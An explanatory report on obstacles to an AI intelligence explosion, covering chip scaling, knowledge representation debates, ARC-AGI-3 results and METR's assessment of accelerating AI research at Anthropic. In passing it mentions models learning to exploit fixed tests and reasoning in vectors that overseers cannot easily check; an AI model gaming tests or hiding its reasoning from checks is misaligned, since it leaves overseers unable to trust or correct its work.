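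Chip production has plenty of room to grow in the long run. Forethought estimates that AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and thinks this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total electricity supply about 3,000-fold. Forethought combines these two increases to get its estimate of five orders of magnitude for chip production. The speed of this growth would depend on how fast machines can build more machines. *The industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that self-replicating robots might double in number in about a year with current physical technology and abundant AI labour. Spending on AI chips already doubles almost as fast, about every 16 months, but it can't continue to do so for very long because it takes money, power and workers from the rest of the economy. Robots that built their own factories could keep doubling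 until they ran short of energy or raw materials.

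## Would AI need a different way of representing knowledge?

More factories would give AI more computing power but wouldn't change how it represents knowledge. A leading model stores its knowledge in billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts its data well. Nobody wrote this knowledge as explicit rules, and it can't easily be translated into them. A model that predicts where a ball will land may have learned something like a law of motion, or it may have learned many patterns that happen to fit its data.

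Both networks would give the same answers on familiar cases, but they might differ on unfamiliar ones. An intelligence explosion would have to take AI well beyond the data people have collected, so some researchers think open-ended improvement needs knowledge in another form. They have proposed explicit programs, causal models (which represent what would happen if someone intervened) and learned world models (networks that predict the effects of actions).

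### What a model can learn from its own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Hector Zenil (2026) makes the argument that ties this question most closely to an intelligence explosion. He later revised the paper with two colleagues, and they claim much less in the revision, which contains the objection to Good described earlier.

Zenil starts with a language model that trains its successor on its own text. Let Q stand for the probabilities the present model gives to every possible text, and Q′ for the successor's. The successor's average loss on the text is

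H(Q) + D(Q ‖ Q′).

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the present model's text is, and training the successor doesn't change it. D measures how far the two models differ and is zero only when they are identical. With unlimited text and perfect training, D falls to zero, so the successor is an exact copy.

A successor that learns from limited text is worse than a copy because it loses variety. Variety can be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If each model learns from N items, every round multiplies the expected variety by 1 − 1/N. Half of it is lost after about 700 rounds when N is 1,000, and after about 700,000 when N is a million. This is a simple form of the model collapse described earlier.

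Real data can correct the drift. In the ideal case, a round in which real data makes up a share α of the training text multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. The original paper argued that an autonomous system must eventually let α fall towards zero, and so collapse. The revision shows that whether it collapses depends on how fast α falls. If the shares in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error remains after 99 rounds. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The calculation leaves out random errors in training, which would build up unless the samples also grew. Zenil and his colleagues no longer say that every self-training system collapses.

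The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing a fixed set of data cannot add information about the world. The original paper claimed that searching for programs escapes this limit, but the revision accepts that nothing does. The limit also applies to a physicist reasoning without new observations. However, computation can reveal what the data already imply. For example, the rules of chess determine perfect play, but AlphaZero had to search for a long time to play well.

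So the choice of method still matters, and here Zenil makes his case for explicit models. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule "list the even numbers", but they also fit infinitely many rules that diverge later. Training a network to predict data rewards it for matching the data, and that reward alone doesn't favour one of these rules over another. Algorithmic probability does. It gives a sequence x the weight

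m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum covers every program p that outputs x, and length is in bits. A program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. No computer can calculate m(x) exactly, but one can approximate it by running many small programs and recording what they produce.

A short program can still be wrong, so Zenil combines symbolic model synthesis (building explicit models) with independent evaluation. The system has to work out what each candidate model predicts and test those predictions against something it doesn't control.

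### Two experiments with hidden rules

The revised paper tests these ideas on a small scale. The researchers took 48 rules that generate strings of 0s and 1s, gave several predictors the first 16 digits of each string, and scored their predictions of the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 digits got 54% right, barely better than guessing. Averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the digits got 75%. But those rules came from a list of 11,250 that included the right one, and the transformer had no list, so the comparison mostly shows that a good list helps. Giving shorter rules more weight in the average, as algorithmic probability does, lowered the score to 65%.

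The second experiment is more informative. Three loops started with eight digits and gathered more over 14 rounds. One loop added its own predictions to its evidence and ended at 54% accuracy. Another received true digits from random positions and reached 99%. The third selected the digit with the least certain prediction and received its true value. It reached 100% and found the right rule in about five rounds on average, compared with seven for the random loop.

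All three loops used explicit rules. The one that failed had the kind of representation Zenil recommends and lacked only outside evidence. The experiment is therefore good support for independent validation, but it gives little reason to think that a new representation would help without it.

Zenil's team also tested 26 language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on sequences generated by simple rules. Their reference predictor favours short rules and keeps a standard code as a fallback, which guarantees that it never does more than 3.32 bits worse than that code. After 24 symbols, every language model had exceeded that limit on its worst sequence, with a median shortfall of 36.5 bits. Instruction tuning and training in reasoning made little difference to how the models treated simple and complicated rules. But the team used each model's immediate probabilities for the next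 digit, so the models couldn't reason about the sequence or write a program. The result counts against the idea that predicting text automatically produces an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't show what the same models could do with tools.

### Systems that can test their ideas

Zenil's theorems about self-training don't cover a system that gets answers from outside itself. The original paper allowed this exception only for a perfect verifier, such as the rules of a game. It argued that a learned judge would degenerate along with the model, and that models would learn to exploit any simple fixed test. Requiring perfection was too strict, because a verifier only slightly better than random selection was enough in the arithmetic experiment described earlier. The revision accepts that a trusted speed benchmark, a sound proof checker or a laboratory measurement gives a system a real signal for improvement.

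AI developers already use such signals for code and mathematics, so the theorems describe a loop that few developers would want to build. The remaining argument is that a system working across *changing* fields needs explicit models to have something worth testing, though this isn't a theorem. A program can find faster code without a model of why one version is faster. But to choose an experiment that would distinguish two explanations of a disease, a system has to identify where their predictions differ.

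Zenil also says that a recursive system would refute him if it only matched distributions of data, with no independent evaluation and nothing equivalent to building models, yet kept making externally verified discoveries in one field after another. Such a system is unlikely to appear, if only because developers have no reason to leave out the evaluation. It would also be hard to recognise. Since Zenil defines model synthesis by what it does, anyone presenting a successful network as a counterexample would have to show that it wasn't building models internally.

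The same definition makes his requirement easier to meet, because even a transformer with the right tools could satisfy it. The new representation might then be something an ordinary network writes down, with no change to the network.

### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to keep neural networks but thinks predicting text is the wrong way to train them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that plans using a world model, which predicts how a series of actions would change the situation. A cost module assigns a cost to the predicted outcome, and the system looks for the series with the lowest cost.

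LeCun wants the world model to leave some details out of its predictions. A video of a street may contain thousands of leaves, and a network trained to predict every pixel would waste much of its capacity on how they flutter. His joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, converts the present and future scenes into lists of numbers, then learns to predict the second list from the first. The lists can include information about the cars while omitting the leaves. Training has to prevent the network from giving every scene the same list, which would make prediction easy but useless.

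LeCun thinks people and animals acquire most of their knowledge of the world by observing it, long before anyone teaches them a particular skill, and that this is why teenagers learn to drive so quickly. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model of this type, learned from over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up a new object and put it somewhere else. This is good evidence that the approach works for short physical tasks, but weaker evidence that it would work for AI research, which consists mostly of code and text.

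LeCun has also argued in talks that a small chance of error at each word makes a long answer likely to go wrong. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* words stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for a thousand words and under 1% for five thousand. But the formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested caught several of their own.

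### Chollet's programs

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system learns new skills from experience, taking into account what it knew at the start. By this standard, a system that plays chess brilliantly after millions of practice games is highly skilled but not necessarily very intelligent.

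Chollet thinks deep learning is good at recognition and intuition but unreliable for exact procedures. A network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than those it was trained on, whereas a program of a few lines can add numbers of any length. Two or three examples may also be enough to identify the right program, but it is hard to find because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible instructions, there are about 10¹⁷ programs that are ten instructions long. Chollet proposes using a neural network to suggest which programs to try, then testing those exactly.

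LeCun would store what an AI learns in a network's weights and internal states, while Chollet would store much of it in programs. Either approach could run on existing chips.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet designed his tests to expose this weakness. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. When Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, the software that gives models from every company the same simple interface, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores compare the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, so 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved.

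Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own way of managing memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol got on the Standard harness, a comparison that exaggerates the progress between the two models.

Memory has a large effect on these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Sol also lost access to its oldest moves as the record grew. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising the record when it got too long, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The lost memory therefore accounted for some of Sol's apparent inability to form a model of the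 game.

Astra's visible notes are the best evidence about representation. Astra invented a compact notation for objects, positions and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

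Astra proposed an explicit model, derived consequences from it and tested them, which is very close to what Zenil and Chollet say is needed. The notes support their view that explicit models are useful, but weaken the case that AI needs a new architecture to produce them. Chollet had already interpreted the success of o3, an OpenAI model from 2024, on an earlier ARC test as a kind of program search, with the programs written in ordinary language.

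The notes don't prove that explicit models caused the success. Astra did best with the harness that preserved its reasoning, which ARC Prize couldn't see. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, which would make these games a weaker test of whether it can handle novelty. The games are deterministic, with fixed goals and a clear signal when the player completes a level. Discovering the rule behind a puzzle that someone designed is easier than finding a useful concept in biology that nobody has thought of. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

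### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

While Chollet's programs and Astra's notes make knowledge more explicit, another line of research makes it less explicit by letting a model reason without words. A language model normally converts its internal state into one word or part of a word, then reads that back before taking the next step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 items, each choice conveys at most 17 bits. An internal state of 8,000 numbers, at 16 bits each, could in principle hold 128,000 bits, though much of that capacity might be useless.

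In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues fed a small model's internal state directly back as its next input. On logic puzzles that required searching through a network of connections, accuracy rose from about 78% with written reasoning to 97%. The researchers think a single internal state can represent several possible routes at once, whereas words commit the model to one. But on school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from about 43% to 34%.

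Vectors are also harder to train with, because each step has to wait for the one before, while a model learning from written text can process all the words together. And they make validation harder. A person or another model can look for the faulty step in a written argument, but not so easily in a series of number lists. An AI system might therefore gain speed from vectors and still need to write its results as code or proofs before anything could check them. (Astra's hidden reasoning isn't necessarily of this kind. OpenAI describes its models' private reasoning as messages that it keeps out of view.)

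### Learning from fewer examples

Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of game levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient and AI to need far more exploration to solve the same games. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the result a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns.

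This is efficiency within a game, by a model that has already trained on far more text than anyone could read. AI is still far behind humans in sample efficiency during training. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars needed many orders of magnitude more driving than a teenager does, and suggests that closing the gap will probably take new paradigms. The comparison overstates the teenager's efficiency because it leaves out more than fifteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. LeCun would say that the cars lack this experience.

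AI's need for many examples to learn from matters much less in programming, where examples are easy to obtain, than in medicine or materials science. A better learning algorithm may therefore matter less for starting a software explosion than for extending it to other fields.

### The paradigm-shift route

Genewein and colleagues treat a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The candidates they mention include explicit representations of world models and learning by trial and error from the start of training. They classify better world models inside present networks as evolution rather than a change of paradigm. By their classification, Chollet's and LeCun's ideas could arrive in either way.

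They also describe faults that might force a shift, because these faults come from training on data that someone else collected. One is hallucination. The training text doesn't come with labels for how certain each statement is, so a model doesn't learn when to be unsure. Another arises when a model learns to act by imitating recordings. If an expert acted on information missing from the recording, the model may copy the action without having the reason for it. These faults have become less severe with each generation of models, but it is unclear whether that will continue.

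The deepest of the possible faults is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from human writing, which is already organised into human concepts, and they may be unable to form new concepts from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science from before Newton in that text. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

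The example is less decisive than it looks, because people couldn't have done it from those texts either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new measurements and mathematics. A model with no instruments would fail for lack of evidence, however it represented knowledge. A better test would let the model do experiments and see whether it invented a concept like force to explain the results. Even if each model did hit the barrier, Genewein and colleagues think very large groups of them might still far exceed human abilities.

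### Could AI find the new representation itself?

If AI does need a new way of representing knowledge, automated researchers might discover it. The discovery would then be a stage of the intelligence explosion, not a precondition for it. Genewein and colleagues note that even AI below human level could speed up the search. Tom Davidson expects automated research to find a more efficient learning algorithm quickly.

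Tom Reed disagrees. He told Transformer that finding new paradigms is "probably precisely the kind of thing" that even very good automated researchers would do less well. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues dropped promising ideas after a few weak results, which gives his view some support. A new paradigm may well look weak at first, as the transformer architecture does in small training runs. Testing thousands of designs could partly make up for poor judgement, but the large tests would need a lot of chips.

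Who is right may depend on which ability AI lacks. An AI system that learns inefficiently could still discover an algorithm that learns efficiently, by testing many algorithms on existing data and measuring how well each performs after a fixed number of examples. Automated research already works well with this kind of score. But an AI system that can't form new concepts would be badly placed to invent that ability. People would have to find it, with AI doing the engineering and running the tests, and the new representation would then be a precondition for an intelligence explosion.

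## Is AI research already speeding up without these breakthroughs?

AI research already seems to be speeding up, at least at Anthropic, although people still run the work and the company trains its models on the current kind of chip. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Before this report, most public information about the pace of research inside AI companies came from the companies themselves.

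### What the companies report

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that the increase implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. To see how this could work, suppose that

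output = coding^(1/3) × other work^(2/3).

Eight times as much code then doubles output, even if no other part of the job gets faster. This is only an illustration, but Kwa finds that all the standard economic models he tried give a figure above two. He warns that others at METR disagree and that only Claude checked his mathematics.

The assumption about quality is questionable. In one test listed in *Notes*, METR's collection of shorter research updates, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If only half of Anthropic's new code were useful, the increase would be fourfold, and output in the example would rise by about 60%.

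Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said Claude had led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam points out that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's graph but completes none of them autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on AI models judging the work of systems much like themselves.

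Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), cites this as one of several methods that give similar dates. But the tasks that AI takes over first are probably the easiest to hand over, and the last ones may need the most judgement.

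In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Twice as fast matters because Anthropic has made it a warning line. By the time AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

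### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, partly to test that claim. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers, surveys, the amount of code, spending on AI agents and records of how efficient the algorithms had become. Anthropic refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

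The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Part of the evidence comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and hadn't released. With only the public models, thezvi writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and its rate was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that much harder to argue, but outsiders can't test them.

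METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is much less confident about this second finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

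Many people had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How reliable is the estimate?

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4.

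| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Months of earlier progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | About 24 (16 to 36) |

The confidence interval covers statistical uncertainty within one analysis but leaves out uncertainty about which analysis is right. At the bottom of the wider range, Anthropic would have gained only about one extra month of progress in a year.

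METR considers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make those companies a poor comparison.

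The starting period may also have been unusually slow. Naam thinks much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors, and a company can probably catch up faster than it can make new discoveries. If he is right, the extra speed should fade now that Anthropic has reached the frontier, whereas it should last or increase if AI is the main cause.

Another limit is that AECI mostly measures well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's models also now score close to the maximum on more and more of its benchmarks. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) likewise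 found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in public models.

METR could also have erred in the other direction. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of the opening sections, includes METR's reasons: some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation could add more speed, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

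Nobody outside the two organisations can check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

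METR disclosed two other problems. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He writes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and he promises a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks. That report would add detail but wouldn't independently confirm METR's findings.

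### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI would have raised it by 80% and everything else by 20%. If the pace is really 1.4 times the old one, AI would have raised it by only about a third.

The public part of the argument mainly rules out causes other than AI. Training compute grew no faster than before. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. This kind of argument could be wrong if it overlooks another cause, and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning.

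The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have a different explanation, which Naam summarises in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The two explanations may also overlap, because a company that buys more computing power to run AI agents is both spending more and using more AI.

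Employees' accounts suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But METR says such reports are difficult to interpret. Its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report (METR, 2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited earlier research showing how badly people judge their own speed-up.

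Exaggeration or a shortage of experiments could explain why a reported 12-fold gain only doubled the pace of progress. In the production function described earlier, with equal weights on compute and labour, 12 times as much labour raises output 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 2.4-fold if it is 0.67 and 3.5-fold if it is 1. At σ = 0.5, going from 6 times the labour to 12 adds only 8% to output. In that case, Anthropic's progress might have sped up only a little further even if its employees really had become twice as productive in a few months.

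METR's finding about bottlenecks doesn't quite rule out a twofold speedup. A shortage of compute for experiments could let progress continue at twice the old pace but not at five or ten times.

If AI is adding 80% to the old speed, Anthropic is just short of its early-warning threshold, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the company could be well below or well past it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the main assessment, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold. METR thought the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic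 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Why a doubled pace isn't yet an explosion

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress has to keep rising. METR's main estimate compares a constant growth rate before October 2025 with a faster constant rate after it. If the rate stayed at that higher level, Anthropic would keep making two years of progress every year, which would be very fast but wouldn't be an explosion.

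What happens next depends on how strongly progress feeds back into research. Suppose that human researchers, with their growing supply of computing power, would produce one unit of progress a year without help from AI. Each unit makes AI better at research, and better AI produces a further *g* units. Those produce *g*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*),

as long as *g* is below one.

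| Feedback, *g* | Pace compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

Feedback can therefore double the pace of progress at *g* = 0.5, half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Progress at that level still depends on people and new chips. Without them, each round of improvement would be half the size of the last, and progress would die out.

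The pace also rises steeply as *g* approaches one. Raising *g* from 0 to 0.5 doubles the pace, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the pace by five. If AI took over more of the research, *g* would grow. Once AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *g* would roughly equal r, the returns to software research. A doubled pace could therefore be an early stage of an explosion or the most that a weak feedback loop will ever produce.

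*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, also models whether feedback could become strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. In September, Naam estimated from the best data then available that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. If by the loop's strength he means something like *g*, then *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI is making research only 11% to 25% faster.

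Naam's estimate is hard to reconcile with METR's central figures, which came out two months later. If AI makes research 1.8 times as fast, *g* is about 0.44, and the loop would need to be little more than twice as strong. But this comparison is rough, because it assumes that the pace has already settled, although each improvement takes time to have its full effect, and because Naam may measure strength differently. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the difference, *g* is about 0.24, close to the top of Naam's range. METR's uncertainty therefore covers most of the gap between the two estimates.

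Naam separates five types of AI self-improvement. The first is productivity gains for human researchers, and the next three add more autonomy but still face diminishing returns. Only the fifth has accelerating returns, which lead to superintelligence. He thinks there has been real progress on the first two, with AI helping researchers and powerful models training smaller ones. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts this would lead to the fifth type without a major conceptual breakthrough.

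METR is more worried. It saw no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But a bottleneck might not be visible yet, because shortages often appear only when a company tries to go faster.

### Real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's strongest evidence is about how long AI can work on real research without help. In September OpenAI published data from January to July on how often its models completed internal research tasks, grouped by how long each task would take a person. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. Their success rate fell to 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, and that length was no higher in July than for the whole period.

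METR's benchmark gives far longer times. The most capable model in its data, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% time horizon of three to four hours. Naam estimates the horizons of later models using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In November he repeated the comparison with newer figures from OpenAI and with the first ones from Google DeepMind.

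| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Benchmark-based estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times as long, or about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times as long, or about 6 hours |

Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to 16 minutes to allow for problems the model didn't cause, namely faulty tools and researchers giving it unclear or unsolvable tasks.

Some of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. An expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Staff at OpenAI and Google are experts in their own work, so they would finish the same task sooner. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about threefold and fourfold. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, while a researcher may ask for something without knowing exactly what a good answer would look like.

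A fixed gap wouldn't matter much if horizons kept growing exponentially. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubled every four months, the horizon on real tasks would be only about 20 months behind the benchmark. Naam's more important finding is that the gap is widening. From June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predict. But that is a short period, and the tasks may have changed, because researchers who trust a better model probably give it harder work. That would hold down the model's success rate even as it improved.

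People draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. Naam finds that its original forecast overstates, by more than a hundredfold, the length of the real research tasks AI can complete. thezvi thinks a doubled pace puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

Both could be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to work alone for long. A researcher who gives AI a hundred 15-minute jobs a week and corrects the failures can save many hours. METR similarly concluded that the acceleration at Anthropic comes mainly from assistance. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life".

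### Human checking and ordinary chips

A doubled pace doesn't require AI that can validate its own results, since people still direct and correct this work. If METR is right, AI research can speed up at least somewhat without that ability, but few sceptics deny this. They usually claim that human judgement will become the limit as everything else gets faster.

Suppose each round of research now takes half as long as it used to, and people's decisions take up two-fifths of the remaining time. If AI did everything else instantly, research would be at most five times as fast as it originally was. To go faster, people would have to decide more quickly or let AI decide. Anthropic could learn a lot about whether an intelligence explosion requires AI that can validate its own work by measuring how much of each round its researchers spend judging results, and whether that share is growing.

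The acceleration also appeared where validation is easiest, since AECI consists largely of tasks that a program or a model can grade. Naam expects "narrow superintelligence" in fields with such tasks, including formal mathematics and parts of programming. A similar speed-up on messy, hard-to-grade tasks would be much better evidence that an intelligence explosion could become general.

METR's own work shows how hard it is to validate progress. A team with exceptional access spent 11 weeks trying to measure how fast one company's models were improving, and it still considers both 1.3 and 3 times the old rate plausible. If research went ten times as fast, 11 weeks of progress at today's rate would take about eight days. Evaluators would have to work much faster than METR did to confirm that the models were really improving, using benchmarks that are becoming less informative.

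The result is evidence against the idea that progress can't *begin* to accelerate without a new kind of chip. It also leaves less time for Dettmers's 2025 prediction, that scaling would last only one or two more years, to come true. METR expects that a shortage of compute won't prevent progress in the next 12 months, which end shortly before the period he gave does.

However, METR excluded only *faster* growth in training compute. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, so its experience isn't a test of a software-only explosion. A better test would be whether a company's models kept improving at the faster rate after its supply of chips stopped growing.

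The evidence is most limited for new representations. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has replaced neural networks, and AI that mainly assists people could speed up ordinary improvements without a new paradigm. But Anthropic has withheld its estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of what is driving the speed-up, so outsiders can't tell how much of the speed-up came from new ideas.

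## How long do experts expect each obstacle to last?

Most forecasts about AI give a date for a milestone, such as AI that could replace a company's research staff, and not for the end of an obstacle. Two people might both expect that milestone in 2027, one because they think AI will have learned to judge research well by then, and the other because they expect AI to try so many ideas that poor judgement won't matter. Only the first expects the validation obstacle to be gone. Claims about when a forecaster expects the validation, hardware or representation obstacle to end are therefore usually inferences.

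### The obstacles researchers name

Field and colleagues asked researchers about obstacles directly. They invited 182 and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Interviewees named compute as a limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of those who named compute saw the shortage of chips as an engineering problem that more building would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

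Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Many said AI lacked creativity. Two said the obstacle was validation, because AI can already produce plenty of ideas but has difficulty telling which are good. A PhD student at Stanford argued that this would be hard because most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify those few, and models tend to learn what is typical in their data. But a scientist at a leading AI company thought models had recently begun to rank their own answers, which they "just could not do" before. This scientist expects human time to stop being a limit once models do this well enough.

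Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Other sceptics thought it possible but said AI would need fundamental breakthroughs to sustain it without human oversight. Without those breakthroughs, they said, it would get stuck at a local optimum, a design that no small change improves. Academics were more likely to see such obstacles, while most company researchers saw a fairly clear path of small improvements. Company researchers have seen more of the technology, but their employers have an interest in optimism.

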